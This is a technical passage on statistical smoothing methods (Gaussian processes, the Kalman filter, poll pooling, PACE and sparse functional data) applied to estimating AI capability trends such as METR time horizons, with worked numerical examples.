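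An analyst can also use nonzero off-diagonal entries in $S$ to represent correlated errors. If all the models' errors share a component with variance $\sigma_u^2$, adding $\sigma_u^2$ to every entry of $S$ widens the curve's interval to account for it. This is an advantage over local linear regression for data like METR's, if the analyst has an estimate of $\sigma_u^2$.

The length scale, the amplitude and $\sigma_v$ usually come from maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data under those settings. With $V = K + S$, its logarithm is

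$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^{\top}V^{-1}(y-\mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|V| + \text{constant}.$$

The quadratic term penalises settings that fit the data badly, and the $\log|V|$ term penalises settings so flexible that they could have fitted almost any data. With only 15 or 20 models, very different length scales often do about equally well. Averaging over the plausible values is then safer than picking the best one, because using a single value makes the interval too narrow.

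Beyond the last release, the estimate returns to $\mu$ within a few length scales, so the long-range forecast comes from the analyst's choice of $\mu$. If $\mu$ is a constant, the method predicts that future models will fall back toward the historical average, which is implausible for a series that keeps rising. If $\mu$ is a line, the forecast mostly follows that line.

### A random walk with drift

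A random walk with drift describes how one release leads to the next. Write $\theta_j$ for the true log horizon of model $j$ and $\Delta_j$ for the months since the previous release:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} + g\Delta_j + w_j, \qquad y_j = \theta_j + e_j.$$

The drift $g$ is the expected growth per month, equal to $\ln 2$ divided by the doubling time. The step $w_j$ is a random deviation from that growth, with variance $q\Delta_j$. "Smooth" here means only that changes between consecutive releases stay fairly close to $g\Delta_j$. This is a weaker meaning than in the other two methods, because the path can have a kink at every release. If $q$ is zero, the path is a straight line, and if $q$ is very large, each estimate is close to the model's own score.

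The Kalman filter estimates this path by taking the models in order of release. It carries forward a current estimate $m$ and its variance $P$. Before looking at the next measurement, it predicts

$$m_j^- = m_{j-1} + g\Delta_j, \qquad P_j^- = P_{j-1} + q\Delta_j.$$

It then moves the prediction toward the measurement:

$$m_j = m_j^- + G_j(y_j - m_j^-), \qquad G_j = \frac{P_j^-}{P_j^- + s_j^2}, \qquad P_j = (1 - G_j)P_j^-.$$

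This is the shrinkage formula again, with the gain $G_j$ as the weight on the measurement, so each model's own $s_j$ enters the formula directly. *Data Fusion and House Effects* (2018), a blog post on applying the filter to opinion polls, notes that the filter's simpler forms assume a constant interval between measurements. Multiplying $g$ and $q$ by $\Delta_j$ removes that restriction, which matters when one gap between releases is two weeks and the next is five months.

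Under a random walk, if one model is unusually strong, the predictions for all its successors start from that higher level. This is appropriate if the strength comes from a new training method that every later model inherits, but not if it is peculiar to that model. To allow for such one-off strengths, the analyst can add the term $v_j$ to the measurement equation, which makes the trend respond less to any single release. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from one surprising result and needs several later releases to see whether the gain lasts.

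### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes, so this pair gives a simple example of one update. The two horizons come from METR, but the scatter between releases is assumed, and the combined result is an illustration, not a published estimate.

Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about 5 hours, or 1.61 in natural logs. The calculation uses a standard error of 0.43 for it. This is slightly cautious, since METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes implies 0.37 from its full width and 0.42 from its upper half. The trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months, METR's figure for models since 2023, so $g$ is 0.161 per month. The calculation also assumes a scatter of 0.3 from one release to the next.

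The prediction for Opus 4.6 is

$$1.61 + 0.161 \times 2.5 = 2.01,$$

which is about 7.5 hours. Its variance is $0.43^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.275$, for a standard error of 0.52. The measured 12 hours is 2.48 in logs, with a standard error of 0.64 and a variance of 0.41. The gain is therefore

$$G = \frac{0.275}{0.275 + 0.41} = 0.40,$$

and the combined estimate is

$$2.01 + 0.40 \times (2.48 - 2.01) = 2.20,$$

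or about 9 hours. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.275} = 0.41$, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 hours. The top of that interval is about five times the bottom, compared with twelve times for METR's own interval.

The assumed scatter has only a modest effect on the estimate, which is 8.7 hours with a scatter of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 9.8 hours with 0.6. The calculation also treats the trend as known, which matters little over 2.5 months. METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the prediction between 6.9 and 8.2 hours. Over a full year, this uncertainty would be too large to ignore, because the same range of doubling times implies growth of anywhere from 5-fold to 11-fold.

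Symmetric errors are a poorer assumption, because METR's interval is lopsided. The prediction lies below the measurement, so the lower half of the interval is the relevant part, and it alone implies a standard error of 0.42. Using that standard error raises the gain to 0.61 and the estimate to 10 hours.

The calculation also treats the two models' measurement errors as independent, although METR gave both models the same tasks. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the actual uncertainty range for the 9-hour estimate would be about 3.5 to 23 hours.

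### The newest model has neighbours on one side only

Most readers of a capability chart care about its right-hand end, which is also where a smoother performs worst. For a straight line fitted to $n$ points with equal error variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimate at date $x$ is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}\right].$$

The second term is zero at the average date $\bar x$ and largest at the ends. An error in the slope tilts the line around its middle, so the ends move most. With evenly spaced points, the variance at the end is

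$$1 + \frac{3(n-1)}{n+1}$$

times the variance in the middle. That is 3 times for five models, about 3.5 times for ten, and close to 4 times for many. At the end of a ten-model series, the fitted line is no more accurate than a plain average of three equally well-measured models with the same true level.

With a fixed bandwidth the problem is worse, because the window at the end holds half as many models as a window in the middle. If every model inside the window counts equally, the variance at the end approaches 8 times the variance in the middle.

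A moving average avoids the extra variance, but it lags behind a rising trend. Suppose it covers the six months up to the newest release, with models spread evenly over that time. The average model is then three months old, so with a 4.3-month doubling time the estimate is 38% too low. In the middle of the series, older and newer models roughly balance and the lag disappears. *On semiparametric estimation of the intercept of the sample selection model* (2023) describes this boundary effect in an economic setting. At an edge, the bias of a local average grows in proportion to the bandwidth $h$, instead of the usual $h^2$. Fitting a local line brings the bias back to $h^2$, which is the main reason to prefer a line despite its higher variance.

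The Kalman filter appears to lose much less precision at the edge of the series, because the analyst supplies the slope of the trend, the drift $g$, in advance. If $g$ is taken as known, each measurement has a standard error of 0.5, and each step has a scatter of 0.3, the variance for the newest model is only about 55% higher than for a model in the middle of a long series.

### Filtering, smoothing and revised estimates

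Statisticians distinguish filtering, which estimates each model using only results up to its own release, from smoothing, which also uses later ones. (A smoother in the broad sense can do either.) After the Kalman filter has reached the newest model, a second pass runs backwards and corrects each earlier estimate:

$$\tilde m_j = m_j + \frac{P_j}{P_{j+1}^-}\left(\tilde m_{j+1} - m_{j+1}^-\right).$$

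The tilde marks an estimate that uses the whole series. If the next model turned out stronger than predicted, the correction is upward.

In the example above, Opus 4.6 came out at 9 hours, above the predicted 7.5. The backward pass uses this result to raise the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 5 hours to 5.7 and lower its standard error from 0.43 to 0.37. The estimate rises without a retest because a strong successor makes it a little more likely that Opus 4.5 was unlucky on its test.

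Published horizons already change for reasons other than smoothing. A note by Kwa for METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the enlarged task suite raised it to 5 hours 20 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records an initial estimate of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, before METR corrected its fitting method. If METR smoothed its series, every new release would also change the estimates for recent models, and a reader could not tell from a changed estimate whether the cause was a better test or the addition of a new release. Publishing the unsmoothed estimate alongside the smoothed one would solve this.

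The smoothed curve is better for a history of progress because it uses more data. Judging whether a forecast or a safety decision was reasonable at the time requires the filtered estimate. Even the filtered estimate can contain hindsight if the analyst set the drift and scatter using the whole series. A fair test of a forecasting method requires re-estimating both at each date, using only the models available by then.

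### Polls as a precedent

Political scientists have used these methods for two decades to follow public opinion between elections. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) combined 66 polls by five organisations before the Australian election of October 2004. Most media polls had 1,000 to 1,500 respondents, but a pollster would have needed about 65,000 in each poll to have a 95% chance of detecting a real change of one percentage point.

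Jackman weights polls taken at the same time by their precision, so two polls with margins of error of 2.6 and 2.0 points combine into an estimate with a margin of 1.5. To connect different days, Jackman treated yesterday's support as an excellent predictor of today's. Each poll then becomes a noisy reading of a quantity that changes gradually:

$$\text{poll result} = \text{true support that day} + \text{house effect} + \text{sampling error}.$$

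A house effect is the bias of one polling organisation, which can come from its question wording, its interview method or the way it finds respondents. Jackman found large biases in an online poll and a mostly face-to-face poll, and small or statistically insignificant ones in the three telephone polls. If several pollsters are biased in the same direction, pooling their polls without a correction only increases confidence in a wrong answer. With the correction, Jackman estimated that first-preference votes swung about 4 points to the governing Coalition, and that the swing was complete shortly after the leaders' debate.

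We cannot estimate the average house effect from polls alone, because raising every pollster's bias by one point and lowering true support by one point fits the data equally well. Jackman fixed the level of support using the actual election result. An earlier version of the analysis, written before the vote, assumed that the polls were right on average, but the result did not support that assumption. *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017), which replicates Jackman's approach, likewise notes that voting intention is observed only on election day. AI capability is never observed directly, so a pooled estimate can track changes in its level but cannot confirm the level.

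Unlike pollsters, evaluators can put the same model through two test set-ups, as METR did with five models when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect. Horizons averaged about 7% longer in Vivaria, but the individual differences varied around that average by about 0.27 in logs, or roughly 30%, part of which was luck in the runs. Subtracting a fixed house effect of 7% would therefore have helped little. METR also chooses a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, after trying each new model on a small set of tasks, so set-up effects can differ even between models tested by the same organisation.

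House effects can also change over time. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) lets one pollster's bias take a new value from the date when it added an online sample. METR's switch to a larger task suite in January 2026 looks similar, but a single new offset would not describe it, because the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. An analyst joining the two series would have to stretch the scale as well as shift it.

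## Recovering many curves from a few points each

A smoother for a single series needs a rule for how strongly results at different dates are correlated. Fifteen or twenty releases are too few to constrain that rule much, so the analyst has to assume most of it. Data on many subjects constrain it better, because each subject measured at two or more times gives direct evidence of how values at those times are correlated.

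In *Functional Data Analysis for Sparse Longitudinal Data*, Yao, Müller and Wang (2005) used this idea to develop principal components analysis through conditional expectation (PACE), a method for records like the CD4 counts.

### Estimating what all subjects share

PACE treats measurement $j$ on subject $i$, made at time $t_{ij}$, as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu(t_{ij}) + \sum_{k} \xi_{ik}\,\phi_k(t_{ij}) + e_{ij}.$$

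Here $\mu$ is the average curve. Each $\phi_k$ is a pattern of variation, such as lying higher throughout or declining faster, and the score $\xi_{ik}$ is how much of pattern $k$ subject $i$ shows. Across subjects, the scores for pattern $k$ have mean zero and variance $\lambda_k$, and the patterns are in order of decreasing variance. The noise $e_{ij}$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Only the scores are specific to individual subjects, so data from all subjects can help estimate $\mu$, $\phi_k$, $\lambda_k$ and $\sigma^2$.

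The analyst first estimates the average curve by pooling every measurement, regardless of subject, and running the same local linear regression as for a single series, but without the error-variance weights. The fitted level at time $t$ is $\hat\mu(t)$.

The next step measures how departures from the average at two times go together. For every pair of measurements on the same subject, the analyst multiplies the two residuals:

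$$C_{ijl} = \bigl[Y_{ij} - \hat\mu(t_{ij})\bigr]\bigl[Y_{il} - \hat\mu(t_{il})\bigr].$$

If subjects who are above average at time $s$ tend to be above average at time $t$ as well, the products for those two times are mostly positive. Their average estimates the covariance $G(s,t)$ of the true curves. When $j = l$, however, the product is the square of a single residual, and its average is $G(t,t) + \sigma^2$, because the noise multiplies itself. The noise in two different measurements is independent and averages out. PACE therefore leaves out the squares, which lie on the diagonal $s = t$, and smooths the remaining products into a surface. At each pair of times it chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

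$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq l} K\!\left(\frac{t_{ij}-s}{h_G}\right) K\!\left(\frac{t_{il}-t}{h_G}\right)\bigl[C_{ijl} - a - b(t_{ij}-s) - c(t_{il}-t)\bigr]^2,$$

where $h_G$ is the bandwidth. The fitted $a$ is $\hat G(s,t)$.

This removes only noise that is independent from one measurement to the next. An error that recurs in all of a subject's measurements also appears in the products, and the method treats it as a real difference between subjects.

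The patterns are the eigenfunctions of the surface, the curves that solve

$$\int \hat G(s,t)\,\hat\phi_k(s)\,ds = \hat\lambda_k\,\hat\phi_k(t),$$

where each pattern satisfies $\int \hat\phi_k(t)^2\,dt = 1$ and any two different patterns satisfy $\int \hat\phi_k(t)\hat\phi_m(t)\,dt = 0$. In practice the analyst evaluates the surface on a grid of times and asks a computer for the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. A few patterns usually account for nearly all the variation, and the analyst drops the rest.

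The squares now become useful. Smoothing them against time gives a curve $\hat V(t)$ that estimates $G(t,t) + \sigma^2$, and subtracting the surface's own diagonal $\tilde G(t)$ leaves the noise variance. Estimates are unstable near the ends of the period, so Yao and colleagues average the difference over the middle half only:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{2}{|T|}\int_{T_1}\bigl[\hat V(t) - \tilde G(t)\bigr]\,dt.$$

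Here $|T|$ is the length of the period and $T_1$ is its middle half. They estimate $\tilde G(t)$ by refitting the surface with a curved cross-section, because covariance tends to peak along the diagonal and flat planes would underestimate that peak. If $\hat\sigma^2$ is negative, they set it to zero.

Yao and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidths and the number of patterns by cross-validation, leaving out one subject's entire curve at a time. For the number of patterns, they found that the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each added pattern, gave similar results with less computing.

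### Placing one subject's curve

Older methods computed a score by adding up a subject's residuals, weighted by the pattern, as an approximation to the integral $\int [X_i(t)-\mu(t)]\phi_k(t)\,dt$. With two points per subject that sum is nearly meaningless. PACE instead takes the expected score given the subject's measurements:

$$\hat\xi_{ik} = \hat\lambda_k\,\hat\phi_{ik}^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_i^{-1}(Y_i - \hat\mu_i).$$

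The vectors $Y_i$, $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\phi_{ik}$ hold the subject's measurements, the average curve and pattern $k$ at the subject's own measurement times. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_i$ has $\hat G(t_{ij},t_{il})$ in row $j$ and column $l$, with $\hat\sigma^2$ added on its diagonal. With $L$ patterns, the estimated curve is

$$\hat X_i(t) = \hat\mu(t) + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\hat\xi_{ik}\,\hat\phi_k(t).$$

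This is the best possible prediction if the scores and the noise are normally distributed, and otherwise the best prediction that is linear in the data. With all patterns included, it is the same as the Gaussian process estimate for a single series, except that the covariance comes from data on many subjects instead of a formula with a length scale.

A 95% interval for the curve at time $t$ is

$$\hat X_i(t) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\phi(t)^{\top}\bigl(\hat\Lambda - \hat H_i\hat\Sigma_i^{-1}\hat H_i^{\top}\bigr)\hat\phi(t)},$$

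where $\hat\phi(t)$ lists the patterns' values at $t$, $\hat\Lambda$ has the variances $\hat\lambda_k$ on its diagonal, and row $k$ of $\hat H_i$ is $\hat\lambda_k\hat\phi_{ik}^{\top}$. A band that contains the entire curve with 95% probability is wider. With three patterns, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80. Neither formula has a term for errors in the average curve, the patterns or the variances, so both are too narrow when the number of subjects is small.

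### A worked example with one pattern

Suppose subjects differ only in that each curve lies a constant distance above or below the average curve, and that distance has variance 0.25 across subjects. Suppose also that the noise variance is 0.41, the figure used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6's log horizon. This combination is an illustration, not an estimate from data. The squared residuals then average 0.66, and the products of different residuals from the same subject average 0.25. The difference, 0.41, is the noise variance.

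A subject has a single measurement, 0.8 above the average curve. The estimated deviation is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.41}\times 0.8 = 0.30.$$

Now suppose the subject has two measurements that average 0.8 above the curve. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ has 0.66 on its diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, and the formula reduces to

$$\frac{2\times 0.25}{2\times 0.25+0.41}\times 0.8 = 0.44.$$

With ten measurements the estimate would be 0.69. The 95% interval is ±0.98 before any measurement, ±0.77 after one and ±0.66 after two, so two noisy measurements still leave a lot of uncertainty about the subject.

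The result depends heavily on the shape of the pattern. Consider an example with the same variances, but where subjects differ in steepness instead of height, with the pattern $\phi(t) = \sqrt{3}\,(2t-1)$ on a period from 0 to 1. One measurement at the end, again 0.8 above average, gives an estimated curve that starts 0.52 below the average and finishes 0.52 above it. The estimate at the start comes entirely from how other subjects behaved, because no one measured this subject then. A single measurement in the middle of the period, where this pattern is zero, would give no information about the subject's steepness.

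### How well it works on real and simulated records

Yao and colleagues simulated 100 subjects with one to four measurements each. PACE's mean squared error for the curves was 43% lower than that of the older method of sums. The reduction was 42% when the scores were not normally distributed, and 10% with 30 to 40 measurements per subject.

Yao and colleagues also tested their method on data where they knew most of the answer. Biologists had measured the activity of 92 yeast genes at 18 time points over two cell cycles. Yao and colleagues kept one to six randomly chosen measurements per gene and discarded the rest. The average curve and the two leading patterns hardly changed. For four genes picked at random, the curves estimated from the complete data lay inside the 95% bands computed from the thinned data.

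The extract of the AIDS cohort covered 283 men, with a median of six measurements per man of CD4 cells as a percentage of all lymphocytes. Three patterns explained 76.9%, 12.3% and 8.1% of the variation. The method could draw a curve, with a wide band, even for a man with one measurement. It could not have done so if every man had been measured only once, because estimating the covariance requires pairs of measurements from the same man.

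*Associating Growth in Infancy and Cognitive Performance in Early Childhood* (Hadjipantelis, Han and colleagues, 2018) applied PACE to a larger dataset under good conditions, with 12,809 children in Belarus, most of whom had seven readings in their first year. Two patterns, overall size and a contrast between size early and late in the year, explained more than 99.9% of the variation in head circumference and in body length. The covariance surface needed a bandwidth of 4.59 months, compared with 1.36 months for the average curve, because a surface spreads the data over two dimensions.

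### Mixed-effects models

Medical statisticians had a simpler tool long before PACE. In a mixed-effects model, some coefficients are the same for everyone and others vary randomly between subjects. The version that Nan Laird and James Ware set out in 1982 includes, as a simple case, a straight line for each subject:

$$Y_{ij} = (\beta_0 + b_{i0}) + (\beta_1 + b_{i1})\,t_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The analyst estimates six numbers: the intercept and slope of the average line, the variances and covariance of the two random effects $b_{i0}$ and $b_{i1}$, and the noise variance. The analyst then predicts the random effects with the same conditional expectation that PACE uses for its scores. In the example of constant deviations, the two methods would give the same answer.

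They differ in where the patterns come from. In the straight-line model, the analyst decides in advance that subjects differ in height and steepness, so the variance between subjects must follow a parabola over time. In the CD4 data, Yao and colleagues found that the variance fell for about a year and then rose. The correlation between very early and late values faded quickly, while that between middle and late values persisted. They argue that a straight-line model would not have produced these features. But when there are few subjects, the six numbers in the straight-line model are much easier to estimate than a whole covariance surface.

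Spline models lie between the two. They build each curve from $M$ standard smooth pieces and give each piece a random coefficient. Rice and Wu left the covariance of these coefficients unrestricted, which requires estimating $M(M+1)/2$ numbers, as Peng and Paul (2007) point out in *A geometric approach to maximum likelihood estimation of the functional principal components*. With ten pieces, that is 55 numbers, which are hard to estimate well from sparse data. James, Hastie and Sugar restricted the curves to a few patterns built from the same pieces, which reduces the count to 19 when there are two patterns.

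### Likelihood methods and the newest estimators

Peng and Paul describe two technical weaknesses in PACE. Smoothing the products one neighbourhood at a time can produce a surface that is not a valid covariance, because it implies a negative variance for some weighted sum of the curve's values at different times. The estimated noise variance can also be negative, and repairing these faults afterwards wastes information.

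Peng and Paul instead estimate the patterns, their variances and the noise together, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[(Y_i-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(Y_i-\mu_i) + \log|\Sigma_i|\right].$$

This is the negative log-likelihood for normally distributed data, apart from a constant. They build $\Sigma_i$ from a small number of patterns plus positive noise, so it is always a valid covariance matrix. The computation is difficult because the search has to keep the patterns at right angles to one another. Mbaka and colleagues simplify it by letting the search ignore this constraint and restoring the right angles at every step.

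Their 2026 simulations compare the main approaches. The table gives the median error of the estimated curves when the true curves contained three patterns. The spline smoother follows the same steps as PACE but smooths the surface differently.

| Simulated data | PACE | Pooled spline smoother | Peng and Paul | Mbaka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 subjects, 5 to 15 points each | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
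| 100 subjects, 5 to 15 points each | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 500 subjects, 3 to 7 points each | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On curves with a more complicated covariance, Peng and Paul's estimator was the most accurate or tied for most accurate, but it failed to converge in 4 to 19 of every 100 runs, while the new estimator always converged. PACE was less accurate than both in every setting.

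The spline smoother's results suggest that PACE's errors come from its smoothing step, not from pooling the subjects or from the conditional expectation, which all four methods in the table use. PACE estimated the noise particularly badly. In the simulation with 500 subjects, the true noise variance was 0.25 and the median error of PACE's estimate was about 0.38. PACE never estimates a variance below zero, so an underestimate could be off by at most 0.25, and an error of 0.38 must be an overestimate. Overestimating the noise shrinks every curve too far toward the average. An analyst starting today would do better with one of the newer estimators.

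### More subjects or more measurements

Suppose there are $n$ subjects with $m$ measurements each. Cai and Yuan (2011), in *Optimal estimation of the mean function based on discretely sampled functional data*, worked out how quickly the error in the average curve can shrink. For curves with two derivatives and measurement times scattered at random, the best achievable squared error is of the order

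$$(nm)^{-4/5} + n^{-1}.$$

The first term depends on the total number of measurements, as in ordinary smoothing. The second depends only on the number of subjects, because even knowing $n$ curves exactly would leave the population average uncertain. The second term dominates once $m$ exceeds about $n^{1/4}$, or about 3 measurements per subject for 100 subjects and 10 for 10,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theory omits constants that depend on the noise and the shape of the curves.

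Zhou, Wei and Yao (2025), in *Theory of Functional Principal Component Analysis for Discretely Observed Data*, compare this result with smoothing each subject's curve separately and then averaging. Smoothing separately requires about $n^{5/4}$ measurements per subject to reach the same accuracy. For 100 subjects, this is roughly 300 measurements each instead of 3.

If all subjects are measured at the same times, the first term becomes $m^{-4}$, which adding subjects cannot reduce because nobody is observed between those times. Irregularly timed records are therefore better whenever measurements are sparse. Hadjipantelis and colleagues were similarly glad that families did not keep exactly to the scheduled visits.

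Zhang and Wang (2016), in *From Sparse to Dense Functional Data and Beyond*, give a formula with the constants included. For equal numbers of measurements, the variance of the estimated average curve at time $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{\|K\|^2\,[G(t,t)+\sigma^2]}{n\,m\,h\,f(t)} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{G(t,t)}{n},$$

where $f(t)$ is the density of measurement times and $\|K\|^2$ is a constant of the kernel, 0.6 for a common choice. With the variances from the worked example, evenly spread times and a bandwidth of a fifth of the period, the formula gives:

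| Subjects | Measurements each | Standard error of the average curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.08 |

The lower two rows each have ten times as many measurements as the first, but adding subjects reduces the standard error far more than measuring each subject more often. With ten subjects, the standard error cannot fall below 0.16, however often each one is measured.

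When some subjects have many more measurements than others, the analyst also has to choose how to weight the data. Zhang and Wang show that it is better to weight every measurement equally when data are sparse, and every subject equally when data are very dense, because more points on a curve that is already well estimated add little information.

The covariance is harder to estimate than the average. For a fixed number of measurements per subject, the squared error of the covariance surface shrinks at best like $n^{-2/3}$, compared with $n^{-4/5}$ for the average curve. Each leading pattern also reaches $n^{-4/5}$, because calculating it averages over the surface. Later patterns are much less certain. Zhou and colleagues note that even with complete, noise-free curves, the squared error of pattern $j$ grows like $j^2/n$. Peng and Paul warn that two patterns with nearly equal variances are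 also hard to tell apart.

Even if we could observe ten subjects' deviations perfectly, the estimate of their variance would have a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/9}$, or 47%. A true variance of 0.25 could easily be estimated as 0.13 or 0.37. In the worked example, the weight on a subject's single measurement would then be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.47 instead of 0.38. The simulations by Mbaka and colleagues start at 50 subjects, and the medical applications have hundreds or thousands.

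### What the data must satisfy

Besides smooth curves and independent noise, pooling across subjects has four requirements:

1. There must be many subjects, and they must be roughly independent draws from one population. An influence that moves all of them together goes into the average curve, where the method cannot distinguish it from the normal course of events. If subjects differ systematically in some known respect, the average can depend on it. Jiang and Wang (2010), in *Covariate Adjusted Functional Principal Components Analysis for Longitudinal Data*, do this, and their simulations found only limited benefit from letting the patterns depend on it as well.

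2. Pairs of measurement times from the same subject must cover the whole period. Plotting each pair as a point, with one time on each axis, shows whether they do. In the CD4 data the points fill the square densely, although each man contributes only a few.

3. The times and the number of measurements must be unrelated to the subject's curve. Patients who visit a clinic only when they feel ill would make the average look too low. Hadjipantelis and colleagues excluded 716 children who had missed two or more visits, because the gaps might not have been random. Evaluators, too, may choose which models to test partly by how capable they expect them to be.

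4. All measurements must be on a common scale. A CD4 percentage means the same thing for every man in every year, so a residual of 5 points in one place is comparable with a residual of 5 points in another.

An AI model with fixed weights contributes only one point in time, so an evaluator would also need a larger unit, such as a developer, in place of the patient.

### Subjects seen only over a short stretch

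Many records fail the second requirement. Suppose a study lasts five years but follows each subject for only one. Measurements may be plentiful throughout, and the average curve may look well determined. But no subject has two residuals more than a year apart to multiply together, so most of the covariance surface is empty. Mbaka and colleagues call such records fragments or snippets.

Three dates are enough to show why smoothing cannot fill the gap. Let some subjects have measurements at dates 1 and 2 and others at dates 2 and 3, with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring dates. No subject has measurements at both date 1 and date 3. For the three correlations to be mathematically possible together, the missing one must lie in the range

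$$0.7^2 \pm (1 - 0.7^2),$$

which runs from −0.02 to 1. A subject's position at the first date might tell us everything about the third date or nothing at all, and more subjects of the same kind would not narrow the range. It does narrow when the observed correlations are stronger. With 0.9 in place of 0.7, it runs from 0.62 to 1.

Estimating a curve for the full five years therefore requires an assumption about how quickly correlation fades. Mbaka and colleagues cite methods by Delaigle and Hall, by Descary and Panaretos, and by Lin and Wang that can estimate the covariance from fragments. Any such method must assume some structure to fill in the missing part of the covariance surface, and data from subjects that never span the gap cannot confirm that structure. A mixed-effects model with straight lines also relies on assumed structure, though less visibly, because it extends each subject's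 line across years when that subject was not observed.

The average curve can also be biased. If the subjects seen in year five come from a stronger population than those seen in year one, the pooled average rises even when no individual has changed.

### Values cut off at a limit

Some instruments censor values outside a fixed range. A continuous glucose monitor, for example, records any blood sugar level below 40 mg/dL as 40 and any level above 400 as 400. *Functional Principal Component Analysis for Sparse Censored Data* (Murphy, Laber and colleagues, 2024) extends the conditional-expectation method to such data. Treating the recorded limits as true values pulls the average curve down wherever many subjects are above the upper limit, and it distorts the covariance. Discarding the censored values also introduces bias, because it removes the highest readings.

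Their solution is to use each censored reading for what it does reveal, which is that the true reading was at or beyond the limit. To estimate the average $\mu$ and total standard deviation $\sigma_W$ at time $t$, they maximise a sum over measurements near $t$, weighted by the kernel. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ for its density, a measurement contributes

$$\begin{cases}\log \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{a-\mu}{\sigma_W}\right) & \text{at the lower limit } a,\\[2ex] \log\left[\dfrac{1}{\sigma_W}\,\varphi\!\left(\dfrac{Y-\mu}{\sigma_W}\right)\right] & \text{between the limits},\\[2ex] \log\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{b-\mu}{\sigma_W}\right)\right] & \text{at the upper limit } b.\end{cases}$$

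The covariance step does the same for pairs, using the joint normal distribution of the two values. To predict a subject's scores, Murphy and colleagues draw many plausible values for each censored reading, given the subject's other readings and the limit. They then compute the usual scores for each draw and average the scores.

In the worked example, suppose the single measurement of 0.8 above average was the highest value the instrument could record. The expected true reading, given that it was at least 0.8, is 1.23. The estimated deviation is then $0.38 \times 1.23 = 0.47$, instead of 0.30.

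Murphy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which a third of the measurements were censored. In one typical setting, the method's squared error was 0.11 for the average curve, compared with 0.51 for ordinary PACE, and 1.17 for the predicted values, compared with 2.02. The results held up when the scores or the noise were not normally distributed.

A saturated benchmark is like the glucose monitor, because a perfect score shows only that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure. An analyst could use the same approach to enter METR's time horizons above 16 hours as lower bounds. Unlike the monitor, which has a sharp limit, a benchmark loses sensitivity gradually as more of its items become easy. If results for individual items are available, an item response model represents this gradual loss directly, so the analyst does not have to choose a cut-off.

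## What could serve as the repeatedly measured subject

An evaluator using PACE or a related method must choose a subject other than a single released model. The table lists six candidates, with approximate counts from public records.

| Candidate | What its curve shows | Curves | Points on each | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's successive models | One company's progress | About 10 with five or more models | 5 to 36 | No, methods spread between companies |
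| A model family | Progress of one product line | Dozens | Usually 2 to 5 | No, sister families share research |
| A task domain | AI progress at one kind of work | About 10 | Up to a few dozen | No, the same models supply the points |
| A benchmark's best score | The record on one test | About 40 | A handful of new records | No, the same models set many records |
| A model's training checkpoints | How one model learned | Dozens, mostly small models | 30 to 160 | Largely, across separate projects |
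| A hosted service | Whether one service stayed the same | 100 to 200 | Up to thousands | Partly, services share providers |

Checkpoints and hosted services come closest to the medical pattern, but their curves do not show how AI advances from year to year. The curves for developers and task domains do, but there are few of them and they tend to move together.

### A developer's curve describes the developer

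Few developers have had many models evaluated. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) tested 192 language models from 36 developers on safety benchmarks. Eleven of those developers have at least five models in the data, and another eleven have only one. Data on time horizons are sparser. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added eight OpenAI models, six Anthropic models, and only one or a few from each of five other developers to its time-horizon data.

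A developer can have many models but few distinct release dates. Alibaba has 36 models in the safety data, but many are variants for coding or images, and five of its Qwen3 models were different sizes released together.

Ho and colleagues give capability estimates for ten OpenAI models, on a scale where the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year.

| Model | Release | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
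| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 1.66 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

These numbers, which go from 1.60 to 2.65, come from ten different OpenAI models, whereas a patient's record follows one person. The curve describes how good OpenAI was at building models. The earlier models are evidence about a new one only to the extent that it resembles them.

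We can put a number on this. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of models' deviations from the industry trend, $\rho$ the correlation between a model's deviation and its predecessor's, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. If the predecessor's measured deviation is $z$, the best linear prediction of the new model's deviation, and the variance that remains, are

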